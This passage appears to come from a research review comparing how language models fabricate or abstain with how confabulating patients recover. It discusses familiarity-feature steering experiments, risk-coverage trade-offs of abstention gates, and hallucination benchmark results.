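None of the four scores for the published features was clearly different from zero. The intervals are wide, though, reaching 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity feature and 0.39 for removing the known-entity feature. The audit makes it unlikely that either feature is the main control on abstention at this token, but each could still account for a third of the difference.

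Another test compared two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. When Che and Li copied the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, almost all of this gain. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

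This result is precise, but it reveals little about abstention. The whole vector can give later layers the identity of the game in the question, while a familiarity signal can at most indicate that the game is known. A model could use familiarity to determine whether to answer and still need the rest of the vector to answer correctly.

### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

An SAE may divide familiarity among several features, so a weak result for one feature does not rule out that the model uses the signal. Che and Li therefore also tested the average difference between a model's activations on known and unknown names. This difference is often called a dense direction because it can involve every number in the activation vector.

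In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the unfamiliar value raised abstention on known names from 30% to 70%, close to the 75% for unknown names. Removing it from unknown names lowered abstention only from 75% to 72%. The signal at that token was nearly sufficient for abstention but hardly necessary, because information elsewhere in the model could still trigger abstention.

Gemma showed the reverse. Installing the direction raised abstention on known names from 30% to only 38%, while removing it lowered abstention on unknown names from 58% to 41%. Gemma's abstention seems to depend partly on this direction but also to require other signals.

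Restoring the direction brought back only 13 of the 50 abstentions that Llama lost to the earlier edit, and 2 of the 22 that Gemma lost. Most of the effect of those edits therefore seems not to have depended on this direction.

The Llama result is partly encouraging for steering because it shows that a familiarity direction can have a large effect within its natural range. But steering made the model abstain on names it knew, so a remedy would still need a gate.

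### Detecting invented names without declining to answer

A model can also have a very clear signal of whether a name is familiar and still fabricate. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. Invented names can be easy to spot from their spelling, but one attention head's activity also separated common real entities from obscure ones (AUROC 0.993).

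Steering the model along the average difference in activations between real and invented entities made it abstain less, although it should have abstained more if detecting an invented entity were enough to cause abstention. Galeone and colleagues also tried an SAE feature that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying this feature by up to 50 times did not change abstention, and the model gave two fewer correct answers.

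They had more success with a direction built from the model's output vocabulary. Each word has a vector that raises its probability as the next token. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". This direction also detected invented entities almost perfectly. Steering with it cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%, and the model didn't decline any of 50 real questions. Whether a direction that detected invented entities could also reduce fabrication therefore depended on how they built it.

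They built a separate direction for declining from words such as "cannot" and "doesn't". Its cosine with the vocabulary-based direction for detecting unknown entities was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four chat models they tried. They interpret this as a sign that detecting an unknown entity and declining to answer are separate processes.

The consistency may come from overlap in the word lists. "I" and "The" are on the same side of both contrasts, and "It" is on opposite sides. If every word's vector had the same length and were at right angles to the others, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The steering results are better evidence for the separation than the angle is.

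Galeone and colleagues then turned the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the declining one:

d_rotated = cos(15°) × d_detect + sin(15°) × d_decline.

Here d_decline is the part of the declining direction at right angles to d_detect, so the weights in the mixture are about 0.97 and 0.26. Steering with the mixture raised abstention from 40% to 73% on 30 questions about obviously invented entities, and from 13% to 60% on 30 questions with more plausible inventions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly declined one of 55 real questions.

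These are good results for a remedy, but the rotation may not have caused them. This test compared the mixture with no steering, not with either of its two components alone. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, abstention rates were between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, and differences that small could easily be chance.

Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented entity, even though its two directions were also nearly at right angles. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that declining does not come from the detecting direction. They acknowledge that, because Llama answered questions about real entities, some information about which entities were real must have reached its output. Many different directions can detect invented entities, so the one they measured may not be the one Llama uses.

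### Removing 200 features from a larger model

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search for familiarity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with it did not change how well the model's abstentions matched its knowledge.

Vicentino then switched off 200 highly ranked features at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of switching off random sets of the same size, but answers about known entities got worse. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%.

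The comparison with random features suggests that the model uses at least some of the features in this group. It may use them to retrieve facts, perhaps as well as to decide whether to abstain. A role in retrieval would fit the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that steering familiarity changes how strongly attention heads attend to a name. But the model was already getting most of these questions wrong, so there were few correct answers to lose, and the experiment is a poor guide to how the features work when recall is good.

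### Why a weak result may not rule out use

A model may record a name's familiarity in several layers and tokens, so editing one token would leave much of that information in place. Che and Li saw this with a direction for refusing instructions. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

The best evidence that Gemma 2 uses its unknown-entity feature is that abstention fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the feature's direction from the weights. This broader edit can detect a dependence spread across the network, which a single-token swap could easily miss. However, deleting a direction everywhere is an unnatural edit, because it also removes whatever else the model used that direction for. Ferrando and colleagues used random features as a control for steering, but not for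 deletion.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide evidence for both sides. They steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish, using vectors 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical natural change in activation between a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly and one that did not. Shrinking the vectors to that natural size removed almost all their effect, much as in the Gemma 2 audit.

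But copying the model's own complete activation from the correct prompt, at the same layer and token, also did almost nothing. It had less than 2% of the effect of copying the activations at that layer and every later one. So copying in a natural value at one layer can have little effect even when the model uses the same information across many layers. These tasks did not involve abstention, so they show only that this can happen.

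Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Earlier studies found that when researchers disable an attention head or layer, others sometimes perform part of its function. This could explain why removal did so little in Llama and why rescue was weak in both models. The explanation is reasonable, but compensation needs to be measured before it is assumed, since it could explain almost any negative result.

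The results also depend on how researchers write a value into the model. For the grammar features, Che and Li tried a second method that matched the requested values much more closely, but the installation score fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and the rescue score from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers read the whole residual stream, and the two methods changed other parts of it differently.

### What a remedy needs to show

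A remedy can work even if nobody knows how the model normally decides to abstain. Developers can judge the method in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, which trains steering into the weights, by counting correct answers, fabrications and abstentions. Similarly, the Granada trial was useful even though it could not show which part of the treatment had helped the patients.

The remedies depend on different claims. A program that uses a familiarity score to decide when to retrieve documents requires only that the score be associated with fabrication. Steering requires that changing the signal change the model's answers. Only the idea that a faulty familiarity signal causes fabrication, and that correcting it treats the cause, requires evidence that the model normally uses the signal when it answers.

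Knowing the mechanism would still help developers predict side effects. Itai and colleagues warn that steering a model to reduce excessive abstention could also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, because the directions for abstention and refusal partly overlap. A developer who tested the model only on factual questions would not notice if its refusals had weakened.

### An experiment that could decide

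A decisive test would need to cover every layer and token that might carry a name's familiarity. Researchers would choose the features using one set of names, then swap the values those features naturally take between names in another set. Copying the complete activations at the same places would show the largest effect that any set of features there could have. Swapping random features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network. Some runs should also hold the later layers' contributions at their unedited values, to reveal whether those layers compensate for the swap.

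If the complete swap changed abstention but changing the familiarity features did not, the model would not be using those features. If installing and removing the features each changed abstention nearly as much as the complete swap did, it would be hard to deny that the model was using them.

The test should also distinguish a signal about a particular name from a general push to decline. Shih and colleagues made a similar distinction in models they had trained to track a changing state over a series of moves. They changed the models' internal record of the current state without changing the written text. In the two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equivalent random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the models' answers changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed them towards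 one answer.

A question about two people could do the same for familiarity. Suppose a user asks where LeBron James and Kobe Bryant were born, and a researcher sets the features on James's name to the values they have on an unknown player's name. If the model uses familiarity as information about each name, it should decline to answer about James and still answer about Bryant. If it declines to answer about both, the edit has probably just made it more reluctant to answer in general.

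The experiment should include names the model recognizes when it doesn't know the fact being asked for, like Karpathy's in the Claude example. Anthropic stopped that fabrication by strongly inhibiting the known-entity features. If lowering these features only to their level for an unfamiliar name also stopped it, that would be much better evidence that the model had fabricated because the name was familiar.

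## How many correct answers each remedy gives up

A remedy can reduce fabrication even if no one knows how it works, but it may also suppress correct answers. How many it suppresses depends on the remedy and on how often people ask about things the model doesn't know, so the same remedy can be worth using for one set of questions but not for another.

### One gate and two sets of questions

Suppose a model answers every question, either correctly or with a fabrication. Suppose also that a developer adds a gate that blocks 90% of the questions the model would answer with a fabrication and 10% of those it would answer correctly.

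If the model lacks the answer to 40 of every 100 questions, the gate prevents 36 fabrications and loses 6 correct answers. If it lacks the answer to only 5, the gate prevents 4.5 fabrications and loses 9.5 correct answers. The gate's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it loses 10% of 95 correct answers to prevent 90% of 5 fabrications.

Let u be the share of questions the model doesn't know. The gate prevents more fabrications than it loses correct answers when

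0.9u > 0.1(1 − u),

which means u > 0.1. Below 10%, a developer might still want the gate if fabrications do a lot of harm. With 5% unknown questions, it pays if one fabrication does more harm than about 2.1 correct answers do good. That is easy to believe of drug doses and harder to believe of film trivia.

Tests of these remedies usually contain many unknown questions. In Brzezinka's steering experiment, two thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented, and the Minecraft wiki lacked the answers to 30% of Thakur and colleagues' questions. Ordinary users may ask far fewer such questions. If so, a total over the whole test understates how many correct answers a remedy would give up in practice. Reporting results for known and unknown questions separately lets developers reweight them to match what their own users ask.

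### Risk-coverage curves

Most gates produce a score, and the developer chooses how low the score must be before the gate blocks an answer. The table adds two settings for the same hypothetical gate. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Setting | Unknown blocked | Known blocked | Coverage, 40 unknown | Risk, 40 unknown | Coverage, 5 unknown | Risk, 5 unknown |
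|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 5% |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 75% | 21% | 95% | 2.1% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 58% | 7% | 86% | 0.6% |
| Strict | 98% | 40% | 37% | 2% | 57% | 0.2% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every possible setting gives a risk-coverage curve. With 40 unknown questions, moving the gate from off to lenient prevents 24 fabrications and loses about one correct answer. Moving it from medium to strict prevents only 3 more fabrications and loses 18 correct answers. Preventing the last fabrications loses the most correct answers per fabrication because they come from questions the gate can't easily distinguish from ones the model can answer.

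A gate that blocked questions at random would reduce coverage and leave risk at 40%, so its curve would be flat. A perfect gate would bring risk to zero at 60% coverage and keep every correct answer. Changing the threshold moves a model along its curve, whereas a better gate or more knowledge lowers the curve. A study that reports a single setting gives one point, which often isn't enough to tell whether a remedy lowered the curve or just moved the model along it.

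Engineers call this approach selective prediction. *Dr. No* cites work on it going back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

### The Granada patients on the same scale

Triviño and colleagues' results fit this scale if correct responses and confabulations both count as answers. The treated patients' risk fell from about 58% to 16%, while their coverage barely changed, going from 66% to 69%. By contrast, when Llama answered without documents, TruthRL reduced its risk largely by lowering its coverage.

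A stricter threshold would have reduced the patients' coverage, so it cannot explain their result. They either remembered more of the items or became better at telling real memories from false ones.

The scale fits the patients imperfectly, however, because there was no upper limit on confabulations. A patient who only stopped adding inventions would show a fall in risk without recalling any item better. Correct responses are a safer measure because they could not exceed 72. They rose from 31% of that maximum to 59%, so the treatment did not reduce the patients' correct answers on average.

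Long answers from language models raise the same difficulty, so counts are clearer for short factual questions. *HalluHard* tests models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models that reasoned more gave longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error.

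### What current models give up

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

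Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or abstained on. It is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, the rate rises to 67%, even though it makes no more errors.

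A higher hallucination rate can therefore accompany a better net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, while its net score was 7 points above its predecessor's. However, Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly what two of the leading models did with every 100 questions:

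| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Wrong share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |

The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding. Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than Carbon. It is the better choice only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one.

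Carbon had the best net score but not the lowest hallucination rate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes it as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon's rate was 11%, while Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, had a rate of 4%. But Argon must have got fewer than half of the questions right, since its net score was not among the top three. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, but was far from the highest accuracy.

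A model can fabricate less without giving fewer correct answers. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate at the highest effort setting fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. We can't tell from this comparison what caused the improvement, because the two generations differ in many ways.

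Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way, answering more questions than Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to a record 67.2%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. That works out at 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score stayed level.

Developers now have some incentive to care about abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the firm's overall index and the absence of hallucination 5%. Even with accuracy weighted twice as heavily, for the model with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, replacing one abstention with a wrong answer would lower the index more than three times as much as replacing it with a correct answer would raise it. Such a model should guess only if it is at least about 78% sure.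 This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one part of one index.

### Selective answering in *Dr. No*

*Dr. No* allows a fairer comparison because it tests several remedies on the same model and questions. The model, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, answers questions about images, and some of the questions had no answer in the image. The method's gate strengthens the push when the SAE features for abstaining are already active. One rival, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and rejects the answer if the model's probability of "true" is too low. Another, dense steering, uses directions in the raw activations instead of SAE features.

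The last column is calculated from the other two. If the share of unanswerable questions is above the figure in that column, the method adds more correct abstentions than it loses correct answers.

| | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Break-even share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 37.5% | 33.2% | not applicable |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 34% |
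| P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 32% |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 27% |
| *Dr. No* | 31.5% | 50.3% | 26% |

The instruction alone eliminated nearly all unsupported answers, but also five sixths of the correct ones. Feature steering had the best balance between removing unsupported answers and keeping correct ones, though its lead over dense steering is too small to show that the SAE was worth using. If fewer than a quarter of users' questions were unanswerable, each of these methods would lose more correct answers than it gained in correct abstentions.

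The results were better in mathematics. Steering the small language model Qwen3.5-2B raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered accuracy on solvable ones only from 71.3% to 69.2%. The break-even share is therefore 11%. But a simple baseline did better than steering on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

Steering also did poorly when an image question was sound but the right option was missing from the list. One measure gives credit only if the model answers the normal version of a question and abstains on the altered one. Steering raised this score from 24.6% to 30.2%, while rejecting answers to which the model gave low probability raised it to 41.3%. The features came mainly from mismatches between questions and images, and the model may need a different signal to detect a missing option.

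### Side effects of steering on other abilities

Steering can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with abstention. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found that steering with SAE features improved the safety behaviour they targeted but degraded unrelated capabilities. Vicentino's removal of 200 features had a more drastic effect, cutting correct answers about known entities from 8% to 0%.

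Developers usually discover such damage only by steering the model and testing it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict it beforehand for 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured two things. The first was stability, or how consistently a feature changes the scores of possible next tokens:

stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|.

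Here Δᵢ is the change in the scores on text i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all texts. A stability of 1 means the feature pushes the scores along the same line every time. The second measure was the number of features in a later layer that the push disturbed, relative to the size of the push's effect on the scores.

Duan then predicted both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and how often they are active together. Closeness should matter because a push along one direction also pushes partly along its neighbours. On new texts, the features Duan predicted to be clean were both more stable and less disruptive in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama 3.1 8B only on disruption. The predictions were weakest, with only a partial benefit, in Gemma 2 2B, the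 model in which Ferrando and colleagues tested their familiarity features.

This could help developers choose which features to try first, but it doesn't predict how many correct answers they will lose. Duan measured disturbance inside the model on Wikipedia text, not performance on questions. Duan's pushes were also much weaker, with a strength of 1, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used 400 to 550. The reasoning about neighbouring directions assumes a small push, so the predictions may not hold at strengths that make a model abstain.

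### Which results can be compared

A ranking of all the remedies across different tests, by the number of fabrications they prevent for each correct answer they lose, would partly reflect differences between the tests. The hypothetical gate, for example, prevents six fabrications per correct answer lost on one set of questions and about 0.5 on the other.

It is safer to compare remedies tested on the same model and questions, as TruthRL and R-Tuning were in the earlier comparison on Llama. When Llama answered without documents, R-Tuning removed about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 12 correct ones. Asking Gemini 3 Pro every question twice removed about 19 wrong answers per 100 and lost 10 correct ones. These similar figures are little evidence that the two methods work equally well, because the questions were different and Gemini started with 71% of its questions right, compared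 with only 32% for Llama.

Preventative steering caused the model to learn fewer of the new facts it was meant to. Retrieval usually adds correct answers, but it also adds delay and computation, and it causes errors when the documents are bad or incomplete. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports the company's lowest fabrication rate yet, but that rate comes from internal tests of its Antigravity agent software, so it can't be compared with scores for short factual questions.

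Most of the patient studies can't be placed on the scale. The man with the clicker had far fewer confabulatory outbursts after training, but his therapists' counts of swear words and outbursts don't show whether he also said fewer true things.

### How users respond to doubt

The right setting for a gate depends on what people do when a model declines or hedges. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep coverage high, but the answers people prefer may not be the ones that help them most.

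In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

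The engine in that experiment included a warning of doubt with its answer. Unlike abstention, this leaves correct answers available to the user. The main version of R-Tuning works the same way, adding "I am unsure" to an answer instead of withholding it. But if a model hedges everything, users will learn to ignore its warnings.

An abstention does little harm when the user can easily look the answer up, and more when the user has nowhere else to look. A fabrication does little harm if the user checks it, but people are less likely to check an answer that sounds certain. A model that rarely fabricates but always sounds sure could therefore still do considerable harm with its few errors.

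## Whether success with patients predicts success with models

Clinical results can guide engineers only if treatments that help patients also tend to help models. The argument that they should goes like this:

1. Confabulating patients can still check their memories but don't do so.
2. The Granada treatment worked by getting them to check.
3. Some language models have an internal signal of whether they can answer correctly, but it has little effect on their answers.
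4. Teaching patients to use a neglected check is similar to teaching models to use one.

If these premises hold, a method that gets patients to check should also work on models. But the Granada trial could not show how its treatment worked, and the other premises need separate evidence.

### Can patients still check their memories?

Triviño and colleagues infer that the patients could still check their memories deliberately, because the treatment worked within three weeks. The patients' average scores for abstract reasoning and for holding digits in mind were also close to normal, which suggests that the brain circuits for deliberate checking had largely survived.

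To explain why patients didn't use this ability, they draw on the work of neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. People check deliberately when a mistake is likely, when they are uncertain, or when a task needs constant monitoring. Normally, several memories compete, and people feel doubt when the memories are about equally strong. In confabulating patients, one memory may be so much stronger than the others that no doubt arises. Schnider's psychiatrist, for example, had years of memories of going to work, and the memory of yesterday's therapy session may have been too faint to compete with them.

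Colás-Blanco and colleagues tested attention in confabulating patients, other brain-injured patients and healthy people. One task measured the Simon effect, in which people respond less well when a target appears on the opposite side from the hand they must use. When a cue had predicted where the target would appear, the effect was larger in the confabulating patients than in either of the other groups. The confabulating patients also had poor accuracy on a task that required holding back some responses, and this was related to damage in the right inferior frontal gyrus. These results suggest that some of the brain systems needed for control were damaged, in addition to going unused.

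The same patients relied more than usual on warnings that a target was coming. *The role of the frontal lobe in attention and conscious perception processes* links this reliance to damage in areas that help sustain attention. This may explain why a therapist's reminders would help even if patients could not keep up the checking alone.

*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) used trick statements, such as one about Moses taking two animals of each kind onto the ark. Many healthy people accept this statement even though they know it was Noah. Only the confabulating patients were unusually likely to accept statements in which the wrong item was unrelated to the right one. Their checks had clearly failed, but this mistake doesn't show whether they couldn't check or didn't bother to. The evidence as a whole fits the view that patients' ability to check is partly damaged and that they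 can use it better with help.

### Do models have a check they don't use?

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion weights that answered "yes" every time it had to judge whether something was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be larger for valid items, and distinguished them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A stricter threshold for "yes" would therefore have improved its answers without any new knowledge. Larger models mostly did not have this problem, and accuracy reached 94.3% at 8 billion weights.

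In medicine, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a classifier reading the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two aren't directly comparable because AUROC covers every possible threshold and a detection rate depends on one. The gap is still large, and the interpretability methods in the study failed to correct the model's errors.

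In both cases, the model had the material it needed in front of it. Missing facts are a harder test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that asking a model whether it could answer a question correctly identified unanswerable questions that its ordinary confidence in an answer missed. The model seems able to make this check when someone asks it to. Asking worked much less well on questions that people had naturally asked with a false premise, and the questions' wording could explain much of the success on the easier test.

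Models also sometimes use the familiarity signal. Brzezinka found that low familiarity predicted which well-known athletes Gemma-4-12B would decline to describe, with an AUROC of 0.955. Among obscure and invented athletes, it predicted abstention little better than chance. So the premise holds for some models and some judgements, but engineers need to test it on the model they want to treat.

### The claim that the two failures are formally the same

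Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, draws the strongest parallel between fabrication by language models and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, writing that it "is not metaphorical—it is formal". On his account, both the model and the patient produce output in one direction only and have no internal way to check it, so both need someone else to catch their errors.

For models, he reasons that each token is fixed once produced and influences everything that follows. A model cannot erase a token, but it can write that its last answer was wrong and give another. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often corrected themselves. After recovering from one error, they recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Practice may not explain the higher figure, since some types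 of error are easier to fix.

Models can also check before they answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the mechanism for recognising a known entity appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this recognition mechanism helped determine whether the model answered.

The claim is no stronger for patients. Borrill traces Korsakoff confabulation to damage to the hippocampus, but McCormick and colleagues knew of no equivalent of confabulation after hippocampal damage. The Granada patients' recovery also suggests that confabulating patients have some internal checks, although the trial excluded most people with Korsakoff's syndrome. Borrill finds the same pattern in email and cloud storage too. There is no reason to expect nine sessions of feedback to help those systems, so a resemblance this broad does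 not help a developer choose a treatment.

### Differences that could prevent transfer

Patients had checked their memories for decades before their injuries, whereas a model may never have learned to say "I don't know" when it has an internal signal of ignorance. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained only on classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so it could tell them apart. But it expressed more uncertainty on questions it could answer than on ones it couldn't, because classical writers use expressions of uncertainty as a convention. Further training on the same kind of text increased its knowledge but didn't change this pattern.

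Fine-tuning can teach the missing link, as TruthRL did, so this difference may slow treatment but doesn't rule it out. Developers could test this by retraining the version of Llama that stopped abstaining after training with the accuracy reward. If it needed fewer examples to relearn how to abstain than a model that had never abstained needed to learn, recovering a lost skill would be easier than learning it for the first time.

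The amount of practice also differs. A Granada patient had 216 chances to answer over nine sessions, recalling 12 items twice in each. R-Tuning used 5,575 questions in one experiment and changed the model's weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested an approach between these two, in which agents save written lessons from mistakes they have repaired. Of those repairs, 76.9% still worked at a second attempt and 67.3% at a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for agents without the method. However, the agents repeated the same tasks, while the patients improved on new material.

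Another objection is that the therapist knew the right answers. A developer who trains a model on questions with an answer key knows them too, so the objection matters mainly once the model is in use. A user who asks for a footballer's birth date usually doesn't know it and can't correct the model.

Trust may be the most important difference. Triviño and colleagues suggest that patients accepted correction partly because of the therapist's medical authority. Models can be too ready to accept what they read. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) planted false statements in longer texts, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital. All but the smallest of the models built on attention, the design behind most chatbots, repeated the planted answer at least 93.5% of the time, even when they had learned the right one. These were base models, and worked examples in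 the prompt told them to answer only from the text, so they were partly following instructions. Still, a model trained to accept every correction could fabricate less but repeat its users' mistakes.

### Persistent and recoverable errors

The type of error matters as well. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate errors that persist however the question is asked from errors on facts the model can state when asked differently. They call the persistent errors "confabulations", using the word more narrowly than clinicians do. They call the others "semantic illusions", after trick questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?"

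They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, using paraphrases, different instructions and different settings for the randomness of the output. When a model got the original question wrong, its other attempts determined the label:

- **Recoverable:** at least one attempt was correct.
- **Uncertain:** no attempt was correct, but at least one expressed uncertainty.
- **Persistent:** every attempt was confidently wrong.

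| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Also invited to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The drop of almost nine tenths in persistent errors overstates the invitation's effect. A question no longer counts as a persistent error if the model says "I don't know" just once, even if it invents an answer on all its other attempts.

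Methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. It makes sense to try rephrasing or rechecking for recoverable errors and retrieval for persistent ones. When no document has the answer, the model should abstain, which Kim and colleagues did not count as a correction.

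A recoverable answer can still be hard to recover. For the median recoverable question, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so asking again would often produce another wrong answer. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that had given wrong ones. In a substantial share of failures, they could decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers, although a different token won at the end:

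margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival.

A negative margin means the rival wins. In most models, raising the correct token's support to a level typical of the model's successes made it win in most of the failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because getting the first part of a name right does not guarantee the rest. The edit also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't serve as a remedy.

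The Granada patients had just studied the material and gained most when they had cues, so many of their errors were probably recoverable. Their success is a reason to expect that checking will help when a model's errors are recoverable, but it is little evidence that checking will help with facts the model never learned.

### How errors lead to more errors

The untreated Granada patients confabulated more after three weeks and gave fewer non-responses. Models can also build on their own errors, and do so within a single answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long answers and checked each claim. He then calculated how much an unsupported claim raised the risk that the next one would be unsupported too:

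relative risk = P(unsupported after an unsupported claim) / P(unsupported after a supported claim).

In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both situations. After a supported claim, the risk was 74% in the small model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives a risk after an unsupported claim of about 80% in the small model and 50% in the larger one.

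The models' uncertainty about the next token jumped when they began to fabricate, but half of that increase disappeared within one token. Their disagreement with a stronger model lasted longer, taking three to five tokens to fall by half. A model can therefore continue from a false claim with little sign of doubt, as a confabulating patient can. When Chakrabarti used the stronger model to steer later tokens away from large disagreements, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%.

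Sadi and colleagues tested whether correcting an early error would prevent later ones. They took 111 wrong answers from three chat models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, and the models could give the right answer on its own for only two of the 111 items. The first error usually came from missing knowledge, and changing it may have helped just by breaking the link to the claims that followed.

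Telling a model about its error may not stop the error from affecting later answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the conversation lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 20% across 11 models. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. Nam and colleagues found that models also repeated planted mistakes chosen at random, so they don't only repeat errors they already tend to make.

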